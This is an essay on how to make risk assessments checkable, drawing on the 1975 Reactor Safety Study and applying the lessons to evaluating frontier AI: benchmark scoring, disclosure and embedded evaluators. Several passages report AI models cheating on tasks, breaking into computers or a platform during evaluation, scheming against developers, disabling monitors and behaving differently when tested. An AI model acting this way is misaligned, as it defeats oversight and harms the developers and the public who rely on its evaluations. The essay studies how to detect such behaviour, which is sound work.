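An assessor who has test scores, expert estimates, trial results and market data has to combine them into a conclusion that other people can check. American nuclear officials faced this problem in the early 1970s. They wanted to know how often a power reactor's core would melt, but no commercial reactor of the type they were studying had ever had such an accident, so they had to work from the failure rates of parts, a few relevant incidents and engineers' judgement. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, one of the officials, Stephen Hanauer, wondered whether they dared attempt the estimate before they knew how to make it.

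### The Reactor Safety Study and its reviewers

Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology directed the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which took 60 people three years. His team used fault trees and event trees to analyse two reactors in detail, then extended the results to the 100 plants they expected to be running by about 1980.

According to the executive summary, someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance each year of dying in a reactor accident. Fires, dam failures, air crashes and other non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely to kill large numbers of people. The summary gave the nuclear probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, so an accident estimated at one in a million could have a true chance from one in five million to one in 200,000.

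After Congress complained about the study's summary, the NRC appointed seven reviewers, including earlier critics and defenders of the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, accepted the basic method because fault trees and event trees are just applied logic. They also accepted engineers' subjective probabilities for single steps, as long as the study identified them clearly. They compared these estimates to racetrack odds, which match the results well over many races because people who know the horses set them.

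The reviewers could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. The study did not account for operators' ability to improvise during an accident, which pushed the estimate up, but its weak treatment of shared causes of failure may have pushed it down. The reviewers were sure, however, that a factor of five understated the uncertainty. In a television interview, The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right but that nobody could measure whether they were.

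Their best example concerned control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction. The team wanted the probability that three adjacent rods would all fail when needed. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 times. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion times. If one failure in a hundred affects every rod, all three fail once in a million times. The team took the geometric mean of these two answers, one in a billion. The ordinary mean is about one in two million, or 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the team's choice "boggles the mind" and found no reason to prefer the geometric mean.

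The team had also applied its results from two reactors to 98 others without allowing for the extra uncertainty. One of the two had an automatic pump shutdown that made one route to a core melt ten times less likely, and many of the 98 lacked it. The reviewers called the study "inscrutable" because they could hardly follow any calculation from beginning to end.

In January 1979 the NRC's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a policy statement that accepted these findings. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. It still let its staff use the estimates to compare alternative designs, but not as the main basis for any decision, and it supported wider use of the method.

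Ten weeks later, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, after a stuck valve let coolant escape and the operators misread what was happening. The study had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not adequately reflect this. According to an NRC history, the accident "rescued" the study from irrelevance. Three Mile Island supported the study's account of how accidents happen, but one accident could not show whether the probabilities were right.

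These faults suggest what a quantified assessment must contain before outsiders can check it:

- every input, with its source and whether someone measured it or judged it;
- enough of the calculation for an outsider to reproduce the answer;
- the reason for each choice between competing assumptions, and the answer the alternative would have given;
- the uncertainty in the inputs, carried through to the final figure;
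- the known omissions, and whether each makes the estimate too high or too low;
- a summary that reports the same uncertainties as the full text.

The summary matters most to policymakers, who may read nothing else. The 1975 summary's graphs of deaths included only people who would die soon after an accident, and only its text covered later cancers.

### Combining different kinds of evidence

Bayesian updating is a rule for revising a belief given new evidence. The assessor starts with the odds that a claim is true and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

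The laboratory trial with 153 novices shows how this works. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 50% chance that AI doubles a novice's odds of success and a 50% chance that it makes no difference. The trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling and a 64% chance of missing one. If AI made no difference, the chance of a null result was 95%. The likelihood ratio is 64/95, or about 0.67, so the null result should lower the assessor's belief in a doubling only from 50% to 40%.

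Suppose the model also gets a high score on a biology benchmark, and she judges that this score is twice as likely if AI doubles the odds. Her belief rises to 57%. A high score on a second benchmark would raise it to 73% if the two results were independent. If the second benchmark mostly repeats the first one's questions, her belief should stay near 57%. Double counting is easy to miss when the evidence comes from different fields. For example, an expert's estimate and a benchmark score may look like separate evidence even though the expert based the estimate on the score.

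Interviews and field observations are harder to turn into a likelihood ratio and are often more useful earlier, when assessors are listing the possibilities. Updating only moves probability between possibilities already on that list. In the triage example, a thousand more accuracy tests would not have shown that nurses had stopped rechecking patients. Someone had to notice the change in the nurses' behavior and add it to the risk model first.

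A safety case combines evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might argue that it can safely offer a model to vetted companies because the model cannot attack a hospital network without skilled help, vetting keeps out most people who would try, and monitoring would catch the others in time. Capability evaluations support the first claim, criminologists can assess the second, and security engineers can test the third. Readers can see which claim each piece of evidence supports and where the argument is weakest.

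The strength of a safety case also depends on how its claims fit together. For example, a safety case might rest on three claims, each with an independent 90% chance of being true. If the conclusion requires all three to be true, it has a 73% chance of being true. If the truth of any one claim is enough to prevent serious harm, the chance is 99.9%. The same prose could describe either argument. Jackson and colleagues say that safety cases are not designed to cover every risk or to estimate likelihood. They recommend using the results of risk models as evidence within a safety case.

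A safety case can also become a way to defend a decision that someone has already made. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft that had a safety case, caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the fleet had flown for 30 years. A developer that wants to release a model has a similar incentive to assume the model is safe, so it should ask some of its staff to look for evidence against each claim in the safety case.

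Assessors can also build several risk models with different assumptions and compare the results. Jackson and colleagues think this may be the most defensible approach. They cite climate science and epidemiology, where researchers use Bayesian model averaging to give more weight to models that predict better. In weather forecasting, this method has produced well-calibrated probabilities and narrower ranges. But weather forecasters can check their predictions every day. Nobody has such a record for AI catastrophes, so the weights would be a matter of judgement, and the control rod example shows how much the choice of average can matter. Assessors should therefore publish each model's result as well as any average.

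In this invented example, two risk models estimate the annual damage from attacks on hospitals and how much of it three safeguards would prevent.

| | Risk model A | Risk model B |
|---|---|---|
| Annual damage with no new safeguard | $2,000 million | $150 million |
| Damage prevented by faster patching | $1,100 million | $70 million |
| Damage prevented by vetting customers | $600 million | $30 million |
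| Damage prevented by offline backups | $300 million | $15 million |

The totals differ by a factor of 13, but faster patching ranks first in both models, vetting second and backups third. If all three safeguards cost the same, a government that can afford only one can choose patching without knowing which model is right. It still can't tell whether patching is worth the money. If patching costs $100 million a year, it saves far more than it costs in model A but loses $30 million in model B.

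Agreement is also weaker evidence when the models share assumptions. If both leave out attacks by hospital employees, they could produce the same ranking and both be wrong. Jackson and colleagues think agreement between models may matter more for decisions than absolute accuracy. Their view is reasonable for choosing between safeguards, but Jackson and colleagues accept that a regulator enforcing a risk threshold may need conservative, upper-bound estimates.

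### Testing an assessment of events that have not happened

Assessors of catastrophic AI risk can test parts of their assessment, but they cannot check the whole against records of past events, as an insurer can check a flood model against flood records. If they wait until such records exist, the assessment will have failed in its purpose.

Sensitivity analysis needs no new data. Suppose an assessor starts from the earlier figure of $10 million in expected annual harm, based on 200 attacks a year, a 5% chance of success and $1 million of harm per success. The table shows how that figure changes when she varies each input across a plausible range.

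| What she changes | Range | Expected annual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | 100 to 400 | $5 million to $20 million |
| Chance of success | 2% to 10% | $4 million to $20 million |
| Harm per success | $0.5 million to $10 million | $5 million to $100 million |
| All three together | Lowest values to highest values | $1 million to $400 million |

She learns that better data on harm per success would help most, and that changing one input at a time hides most of the uncertainty, because several inputs could be wrong in the same direction. Jackson and colleagues also suggest checking whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. If they do, the risk model is at least coherent. But sensitivity analysis can't show that a risk model is true or reveal a cause that the analysts left out.

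Analysts can also test one link of the risk pathway against real data. Jackson and colleagues, like Murray and colleagues, propose comparing a risk model's estimates with the results of uplift trials. Analysts should do this before adding a trial's results to the model, or they will be testing the model against data used to build it. Such checks can produce large surprises. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, novices succeeded far less often than the researchers had assumed when planning it.

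Lewis and colleagues described a similar check on the Reactor Safety Study. During a test, operators of an American-designed reactor in Germany had found that its emergency shutdown system did not work. This was the only such failure in 659 years of reactor operation. With monthly tests, a fault would last about two weeks before anyone found it, so the chance of the system being broken when needed was roughly 1/659 × 2/52, or 6 in 100,000. This was four to five times the study's estimate. But with only one failure, the true rate could plausibly be 40 times lower or five times higher, so the check cast doubt on the estimate but did not refute it.

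A successful check supports only the link that the analysts tested. It doesn't show that they were right about how the steps depend on one another.

Backtesting compares a risk model's predictions with past events. For catastrophes, these are usually smaller incidents of the same kind. Suppose a risk model predicts 100 attacks a year that cost more than $1 million and ten that cost more than $10 million, and the records show 95 and 11. The model fits the records well in that range. If attacks continue to become ten times rarer as they become ten times more costly, an attack costing more than $10 billion should happen about once a century. But another risk model, in which hundreds of hospitals depend on one supplier, could predict the same number of small attacks and a $10 billion attack every decade. Records of small attacks could not show which model was right.

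Jackson and colleagues report that estimates of damage from cyberattacks vary widely between sources and that databases of software weaknesses usually don't record whether AI played a part. As attackers come to use AI routinely, recent attacks made without it will become harder to find. Backtesting could then show whether a risk model predicts the number of attacks, but not how many of them AI caused. Researchers would probably need trials with recruited participants to measure that.

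Finally, analysts can keep a register of their assumptions, with the evidence for each and the events that should make them reconsider it. For the hospital example, part of it might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Confidence | Reconsider if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers make about 200 attempts a year | Incident reports | Moderate | A new attack campaign begins |
| Novices cannot complete an attack with this model | Trial with last year's model | Low | A much more capable model comes out |
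| The provider blocks most suspicious accounts | Provider's usage logs | Moderate | The logs show attackers getting through |
| Hospitals restore their records within a day | Two practice drills | Low | A real outage lasts longer |

The experts at Jackson and colleagues' workshop disagreed about how often to update risk models. Most thought that updates should happen when the evidence changes, not just on a fixed schedule. An annual review could come eleven months after a new AI model had made the assessment obsolete, or waste time when nothing had changed. Updating when the evidence changes only works if someone has access to the relevant data and the authority to reopen the assessment.

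Listing assumptions in a register makes them easier to test. If the 1975 team had written down its assumption that the other 98 reactors had the same safety equipment as the two it analysed, someone could have checked by asking the plants' operators. Listed assumptions may still be false, and a register leaves out any that nobody has noticed.

### Reducing the influence of analysts' choices

Analysts make many small decisions, and they may unconsciously favour those that give the result they expect. With preregistration, they publish their main question and method of analysis before they see the data. Choosing the main question in advance matters because a study with many outcomes will often show an apparent effect by chance. If AI has no effect on any of 20 independent outcomes, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

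There is some evidence from medicine that trials are less likely to find a benefit when researchers must register their main outcome in advance. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large American trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, when registration was not required, 17 of 30 trials found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 afterwards. Other things, such as the standard of ordinary care, also changed over those years, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

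In a risk assessment, analysts could preregister the rule for combining experts' estimates, the scenarios they will include and the level of risk at which they would advise against release. Jackson and colleagues expect that thresholds set in advance will require simpler and more repeatable risk models than exploratory work does. Preregistration does not correct a badly chosen question. Analysts should still be free to respond to something unexpected if they disclose the departure from their plan, as Hong and colleagues did with their pooled analysis.

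Blinding keeps people from knowing something that could bias their judgement, such as which participants in the laboratory trial had used AI. Analysts can also blind themselves, as some physicists do, by having a colleague multiply all the damage figures by a secret number and reveal it only after the analysts have chosen their methods. This would prevent them from choosing a method because it brought the total below the regulator's limit. Blinding would not correct a mistaken belief that all the analysts share.

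Replication means repeating a study with new data. It can show that a result was not a fluke, but a failed replication is hard to interpret in this field. If a second trial with a newer model produces a different result, either the first result was wrong or the two models behave differently. Researchers can tell which only if they still have access to the original model.

In an independent reanalysis, other analysts work with the same data. Silberzahn and colleagues (2018), in *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees show more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. Estimates across all teams ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for players with darker skin to almost three times the odds. A single team's confidence interval would have missed this variation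 between analysts, because it accounts only for chance in the data.

*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* compares the 1978 review by Lewis and colleagues with two by the Electric Power Research Institute, the American power industry's research organisation. It concludes that the Reactor Safety Study's average estimate was most likely 12 times too high and at most four times too low, and that its error bars were too small by a factor of 13. It therefore agrees with Lewis and colleagues that the study understated its uncertainty, but it also concludes that the estimate was probably too high, whereas they thought the evidence did not show the direction of the error. The industry had an interest in showing that reactors were safer than the study claimed, so a regulator should have checked the inputs behind the factor of 12 before relying on it.

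### Scoring rules and errors in benchmarks

A single scoring decision can change a result more than statistical error does. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's June 2026 estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

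The scoring rule matters a lot. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length. It succeeds honestly in 45, cheats in 20 and fails in 35.

| How testers score the 20 cheating attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As failures | 45% |
| By leaving them out | 56% |
| As successes | 65% |

Tasks of this length are beyond the model's time horizon under the first rule, because it completes fewer than half of them, but within it under the other two. If the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, a difference of 10 or 20 percentage points in that rate can change the time horizon by a large amount.

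The right rule depends on what the assessor wants to know. If the model cheats by finding the answer in a file the testers left behind, its success is weak evidence about how it would perform against a real hospital network, which has no such file. If it cheats by breaking into a computer the testers had told it to leave alone, that ability would help a real attacker, and an assessor studying loss of control would want to count the attempt separately. Testers should publish the results under every reasonable rule, along with the number of attempts each rule affects. Someone who saw only the figure of 11.3 hours, or only the figure of 270 hours, would not know how much the result depended on the choice of rule.

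METR did not consider the June figures robust. A month earlier, it had called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and two of the three estimates are well above that. Using 71 hours as a precise input to a risk model would therefore overstate how accurately it was measured.

The benchmark may also contain errors. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, its collection of very difficult mathematics problems. The update addressed errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier now has 43 problems instead of 50. Many errors remained until the audit even though specialists had written the problems and the benchmark was well known.

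Errors like these can hide a dangerous ability. If ten of a benchmark's 50 answers are wrong, a model that solves every problem correctly will score 80%, so a developer that had promised to add safeguards at 85% would never have to add them. Murray and colleagues' method for estimating uplift has a similar weakness, because it relies on a few tasks of increasing difficulty. If the hardest task had a faulty answer, no AI system could appear to reach that level, and the estimated risk would stay too low.

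Auditors should check a random sample of a benchmark's problems as well as those that models usually fail. If they checked only the failures, they would find correct answers marked wrong but miss wrong answers marked right, so every correction would raise the scores. After an audit, the benchmark's owner should rescore older models where possible, so that the corrections do not look like a sudden improvement in AI.

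### Rating uncertainty as well as severity

Risk science, a field that grew out of work on nuclear power, food safety and similar hazards, studies how to assess and communicate risk in general. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposes using the field's methods to evaluate AI. It reviews 21 measures that researchers use to test hiring tools for unfairness. Twenty measure how severe the unfairness is, and only one is a probability. Of 28 sets of results, 21 gave a single figure with no indication of how much it might vary.

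Wilson and colleagues want evaluators to report two kinds of uncertainty alongside severity. Stochastic uncertainty comes from chance, such as which job applicants happen to be in the sample. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something, such as whether a test resembles real hiring, and more research can reduce it.

They demonstrate this by reanalysing an experiment in which a language model ranked equally qualified candidates whose names suggested that they were Black or white men. On average, the group that did worse was selected at 76% of the other group's rate. A common American rule of thumb treats anything below 80% as discriminatory. By that standard, the model discriminated in 55% of cases (95% confidence interval: 54% to 57%).

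The choice of threshold affected the result far more than chance did, so the narrow interval makes the answer look better established than it is. When the researchers used a threshold of 67%, the smallest gap that would be statistically significant with 50 selected candidates, the share of discriminatory cases fell to 21%. They suggest reporting the probability of harm as between about 20% and 57%. Even this range is probably too narrow, since it covers only two thresholds and one measure of unfairness. The 67% threshold is also a questionable definition of harm, because it depends on the number of candidates. With more candidates, a smaller gap would be statistically significant.

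The proposed AI Risk Report Card puts this information on one page. It describes the activity and the possible harm, rates the severity and both kinds of uncertainty, and ends with an overall risk level. In the hiring example, moderate harm, minimal variability and high epistemic uncertainty combine to give an overall rating of "very high risk".

The overall rating of "very high" could mislead someone who read nothing else on the card, because it partly reflects how little the evaluators know about how such tools behave in real hiring. A regulator might restrict the product if the harm is severe and well understood, but order more research if it is moderate and poorly understood. The separate ratings show which case applies, so they are more useful than the combined label. Wilson and colleagues say that nobody has yet tested whether the card helps its readers.

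The proposal also comes from a field with plenty of data. The hiring experiment used almost 40,000 combinations of job descriptions and candidates, whereas someone assessing the risk of a national hospital shutdown has no past cases to draw on. Epistemic uncertainty would nearly always be high for systemic risks, so a single overall rating of it would add little information. Assessors could add more by rating each step of the risk pathway separately. For the hospital shutdown, they might have strong knowledge of how well the model performs on hacking exercises, moderate knowledge of how quickly hospitals install patches and weak knowledge of how many people would attempt an attack. A provider that currently reports a risk as "moderate" under the EU code could add these ratings in a few lines, and a regulator would then know which estimate to question first.

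## Independent review and disclosure

Outsiders can question a risk estimate only if they have evidence to check it against. Suppose a developer reports that its new model adds little to the risk of attacks on hospitals, and rates its knowledge of every step as strong. The developer holds nearly all the evidence, including test logs, usage data and records of internal incidents, and it will earn more if the conclusion is favourable. But publishing all the evidence could cause harm. Attackers might learn from the logs which weaknesses the model found, and competitors might benefit from details of its training.

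According to Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told a workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Hiring outside evaluators only partly solves this problem if the developer decides which results to publish. For example, if a model is too dangerous to release, each evaluator might have a 20% chance of missing the danger. If the developer consults five evaluators in private and publishes only the most favourable report, the chance of the public seeing a clean result rises to 67%, assuming the evaluators' errors are independent. Even if the published report were honest and competent, readers would need to know about the other four.

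### What a reader needs to know

Six kinds of information would let an outsider check most of an assessment. The table applies them to the hospital example.

| Information | What a reader could check |
|---|---|
| Methods | Whether testers gave the model the tools and time a real gang would have |
| Access granted and refused | Whether evaluators asked for incident records and did not get them |
| Assumptions | Whether the estimate depends on hospitals restoring their records within a day |
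| Uncertainty | Whether the harm could plausibly be ten times higher |
| Dissent | Whether any evaluator thought the release was unsafe, and why |
| Funding | Whether the evaluator's next contract depends on the developer |

A developer's refusals to share records are easy to overlook because they leave no trace in the results. If the records contain one serious incident and evaluators see a random 40% of them, they have a 60% chance of missing it. If the developer chose which 40% to show them, nobody can calculate that chance. In both cases, evaluators who missed the incident could truthfully write that they found no serious incidents.

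Existing standards cover different parts of this list. STREAM, a 2025 reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, focuses on what a test measures, how the testers ran it and how the results affected the developer's decisions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, mainly addresses access, dissent and funding. The signatories want evaluators to disclose their methods, findings and terms of access, and to be free to explain where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff. They also oppose any payment that depends on the findings. They cite the AEF-1 standard, which some evaluators have begun to adopt, as an example of how to standardise such terms.

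Public bodies have also produced guidance. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out best practice for automated tests. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government department ISED, proposes reporting principles for developers, government agencies and independent researchers alike, though their roles and interests differ.

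These documents mostly concern tests of models and developers. A systemic risk assessment also draws on market data, expert panels and trials with people, and readers need equivalent details about those. For an expert panel, they need to know who chose the members, who declined to take part and how the analysts combined the estimates.

### Different details for different readers

Tiered disclosure gives different audiences different amounts of detail about the same assessment. Participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe supported sharing the broad findings of risk models widely, while limiting detailed scenarios and numbers to trusted technical bodies. Some thought the structure of a risk model is often more useful to outsiders than its exact inputs, which can be more sensitive and apply to fewer situations.

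An assessment of the risk to hospitals could be divided like this:

| Part of the assessment | The public | Accredited researchers | The regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk pathway | A diagram of the main steps | The full risk model, with dangerous steps described only in general terms | Every step, including the weaknesses the model exploited |
| Expected harm | The range, and the assumptions that affect it most | Each input with its source | Inputs taken from intelligence reports or customers' records |
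| Capability evaluations | Scores, number of attempts, and the tools and time allowed | A sample of tasks and transcripts, on a secure computer | All tasks and transcripts, and the model without its safeguards |
| Expert estimates | Panel members' names, and their estimates without names attached | The reasons behind each estimate | Full records of the discussions |
| Outside evaluators | Who they were, who paid them, what they were refused and where they disagreed | Their reports without dangerous details | Complete reports and contracts |

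The public could judge whether the argument is complete, and researchers could recalculate the result. For example, a hospital economist who disagreed with the assumed cost of an attack could substitute her own figure. Only the regulator could compare the inputs with the developer's original records.

Keeping the most dangerous details to a small group makes leaks less likely. If 200 researchers each have a 0.5% chance per year of leaking such a detail, the chance of at least one leak is about 63% a year. With five officials, it would be about 2.5%.

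The main weakness of tiered disclosure is that a developer can label embarrassing information as dangerous. The AI Evaluator Forum letter would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. A published report should also mark each redaction, give the reason for it and state whether the missing material affects the conclusion. Someone other than the developer should settle disputes and decide who counts as an accredited researcher, or the developer could exclude its critics.

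A developer could also publish a cryptographic hash of the full report, a short code calculated from the text that changes if even one word does. The regulator could later recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had rewritten the confidential version after an accident. The hash would not show whether the original was accurate.

### Judging whether an evaluator is qualified and independent

Tiered disclosure relies on the evaluators who see the confidential evidence. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, is developing a way to score these evaluators. It presented a proposal to experts from 19 organisations in July 2026 and published a report on the discussion in October. According to the Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the risk in question, be skilled in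 running evaluations, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence. Participants suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office says its views may change as the field develops.

Scores can show degrees of independence that a yes-or-no rule would miss, but averaging them with scores for other qualities can hide a serious fault. Suppose one evaluator scores 9 out of 10 for skill and 2 for independence, while another scores 5 and 6. Both average 5.5, yet the first may not be independent enough to report an unfavourable finding. Setting a minimum score for each quality would prevent this.

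The choice of participants may also have shaped the discussion. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), issued in June, asked for experience in evaluating general-purpose models or a strong record in AI governance. These criteria are sensible for a workshop on evaluators, but they favour people whom the AI Office may later score. They also largely exclude people such as criminologists and hospital administrators who have never worked on AI, although these people may know more about the later steps of a risk pathway.

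Evaluators find it hard to be financially independent while the developers they evaluate pay them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that the field needs a viable business model. An evaluator that earns half its income from one developer knows that a harsh report could lose it that income, even if the developer makes no threat. Some evaluators have rules about conflicts of interest. Apollo Research, for example, excludes staff from evaluating organisations in which they have a financial interest. This rule covers the interests of individual staff but not the evaluator's own dependence on a client.

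Evidence from another field suggests that how auditors are paid matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a system in which auditors were randomly assigned to factories and paid from a central fund, while other technicians repeated some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of payment. Estimates of catastrophic risk are also harder to repeat than pollution measurements.

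Jackson and colleagues think that randomly assigning evaluators to developers, among other arrangements, deserves more research. Participants at their workshop also thought that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it. Developers object that some of the best evaluators learned their skills by working with developers, and that a randomly chosen evaluator might know nothing about the relevant risk. A regulator could address the second objection by choosing at random from a list of evaluators qualified in that risk.

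Even with independent funding, evaluators would depend on developers for access and could do little if they were not invited back. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes an imbalance of power between them, with no uniform rules. The AI Evaluator Forum letter calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. A developer might still avoid both safeguards by quietly declining to renew an agreement, so evaluators would be more secure if a regulator could require access.

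### Working inside the developer

Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. A model may cause harm while the developer is using it internally, long before release. Many risks depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model and how staff respond to a warning. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

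Apollo gives the example of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Apollo says the problem arose much earlier in development than when outsiders usually test a model, so tests of the final version could not have caught it.

Embedded evaluation would give outsiders a much earlier view. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, issued in November 2026 for a January 2027 workshop, defines it as giving qualified independent evaluators employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documentation over an extended period. An embedded evaluator could read an internal warning that a model had bypassed a security control, ask the engineer who wrote the warning what happened next, and check whether anyone fixed the fault.

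*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), by Charnock, Williams and colleagues at the research organisation GovAI, recommends that assessments first cover how a developer monitors its internal AI agents, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and whether its models behave as intended. It also calls for continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for escalating urgent concerns. Evaluators should have the same access as staff who do similar risk assessments or, where appropriate, senior alignment researchers.

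Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses on "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developer. The evaluators it proposes would start with the developer's safety claims and try to verify or refute them. For example, if a developer claimed that its model had never tried to disable a monitor during internal use, evaluators would search the relevant records for counterexamples and publish what they found.

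A specific claim makes it easier to say what evidence would prove the developer wrong. But evaluators who test only claims could miss a danger the developer never mentioned. GovAI's continuous assessment gives them a better chance of noticing unexpected changes, though readers may find it harder to judge what a general search has ruled out. Evaluators could combine the two approaches by spending part of their time testing claims and the rest on their own questions.

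Both proposals focus on what happens inside the developer. For a risk such as cyber-attacks, an embedded team could also include a criminologist who studies the accounts the developer has blocked, to learn what attackers wanted and where they gave up. The team still could not measure effects that depend on several developers at once, such as higher prices across a market.

In its November call, the AI Office asked for advice on the details that would decide how much evaluators can find out:

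- **Access:** whether evaluators should see internal-only models, training data, usage logs, monitoring systems and incident records, how long they should stay, and who should settle disputes about expanding the assessment.
- **Redaction:** on what grounds and for how long a provider may withhold or delay material, and how a report should indicate whether the missing material affects its conclusions.
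- **Publication:** whether evaluators may publish their terms, the access they received and were refused, their methods, their findings and their evidence.

The AI Office also asked which systemic risks suit embedded evaluation, and whether individual evaluators should rotate or observe a cooling-off period between jobs. Someone who spends two years in a developer's office learns how its systems work, but may also make friends there or hope to be hired. Rotation reduces these conflicts of interest but loses the evaluator's experience with those systems.

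### What OpenAI's pilots allow

OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November 2026 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms differ considerably.

| Evaluator | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | It cannot freely publish what employees say |
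| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first assessment covers only that training run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | How models work internally, to help monitor and correct their training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six Apollo staff will work within OpenAI for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project. Both pilots are much shorter than the continuous assessment GovAI recommends.

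Apollo's terms with OpenAI show how an evaluator and a developer can compromise over publication. According to extracts in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

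This last right is valuable because it lets readers know that evidence is missing, but it would not help if an employee was afraid to mention the problem in the first place. OpenAI also approves in advance which employees Apollo can speak to. Apollo's evaluators must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

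Critics say these terms fall short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out to Boise State Public Radio that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI can also approve each member of the evaluators' teams. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but other critics make similar objections to the restricted access.

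OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It also says that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Some restrictions are reasonable in a first trial, since a private message may contain a customer's data or an employee's medical history. But privacy doesn't justify every limit, and the developer could remove such material instead of closing the whole messaging system to evaluators.

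Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots but notes that none of them tests whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work. Goodfire may make OpenAI's models safer, but an evaluator whose main task is to help the developer should not later serve as its independent auditor.

More access would not automatically produce better evidence, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff and a researcher from another organisation spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had significantly worse judgement than human researchers. They needed more time and people as well as more documents.

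### The shortage of evaluators

Apollo's pilot will take the equivalent of one person working full-time for two years. If 50 models each needed a similar assessment every year, evaluators would need 100 full-time staff for this one kind of risk. Assessing cyber-attacks, biological weapons and manipulation would require more people with different skills. Some evaluators could examine several related models together, but the work would still be too much for a handful of small organisations.

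A think tank called interface proposed that the EU code require third-party assessments by default, with an exemption only if a provider could not find a qualified assessor within four weeks. This would make new organisations more confident that there would be work for them. The final code similarly exempts providers that search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and find nobody suitable. Providers that use the exemption must account for the extra uncertainty.

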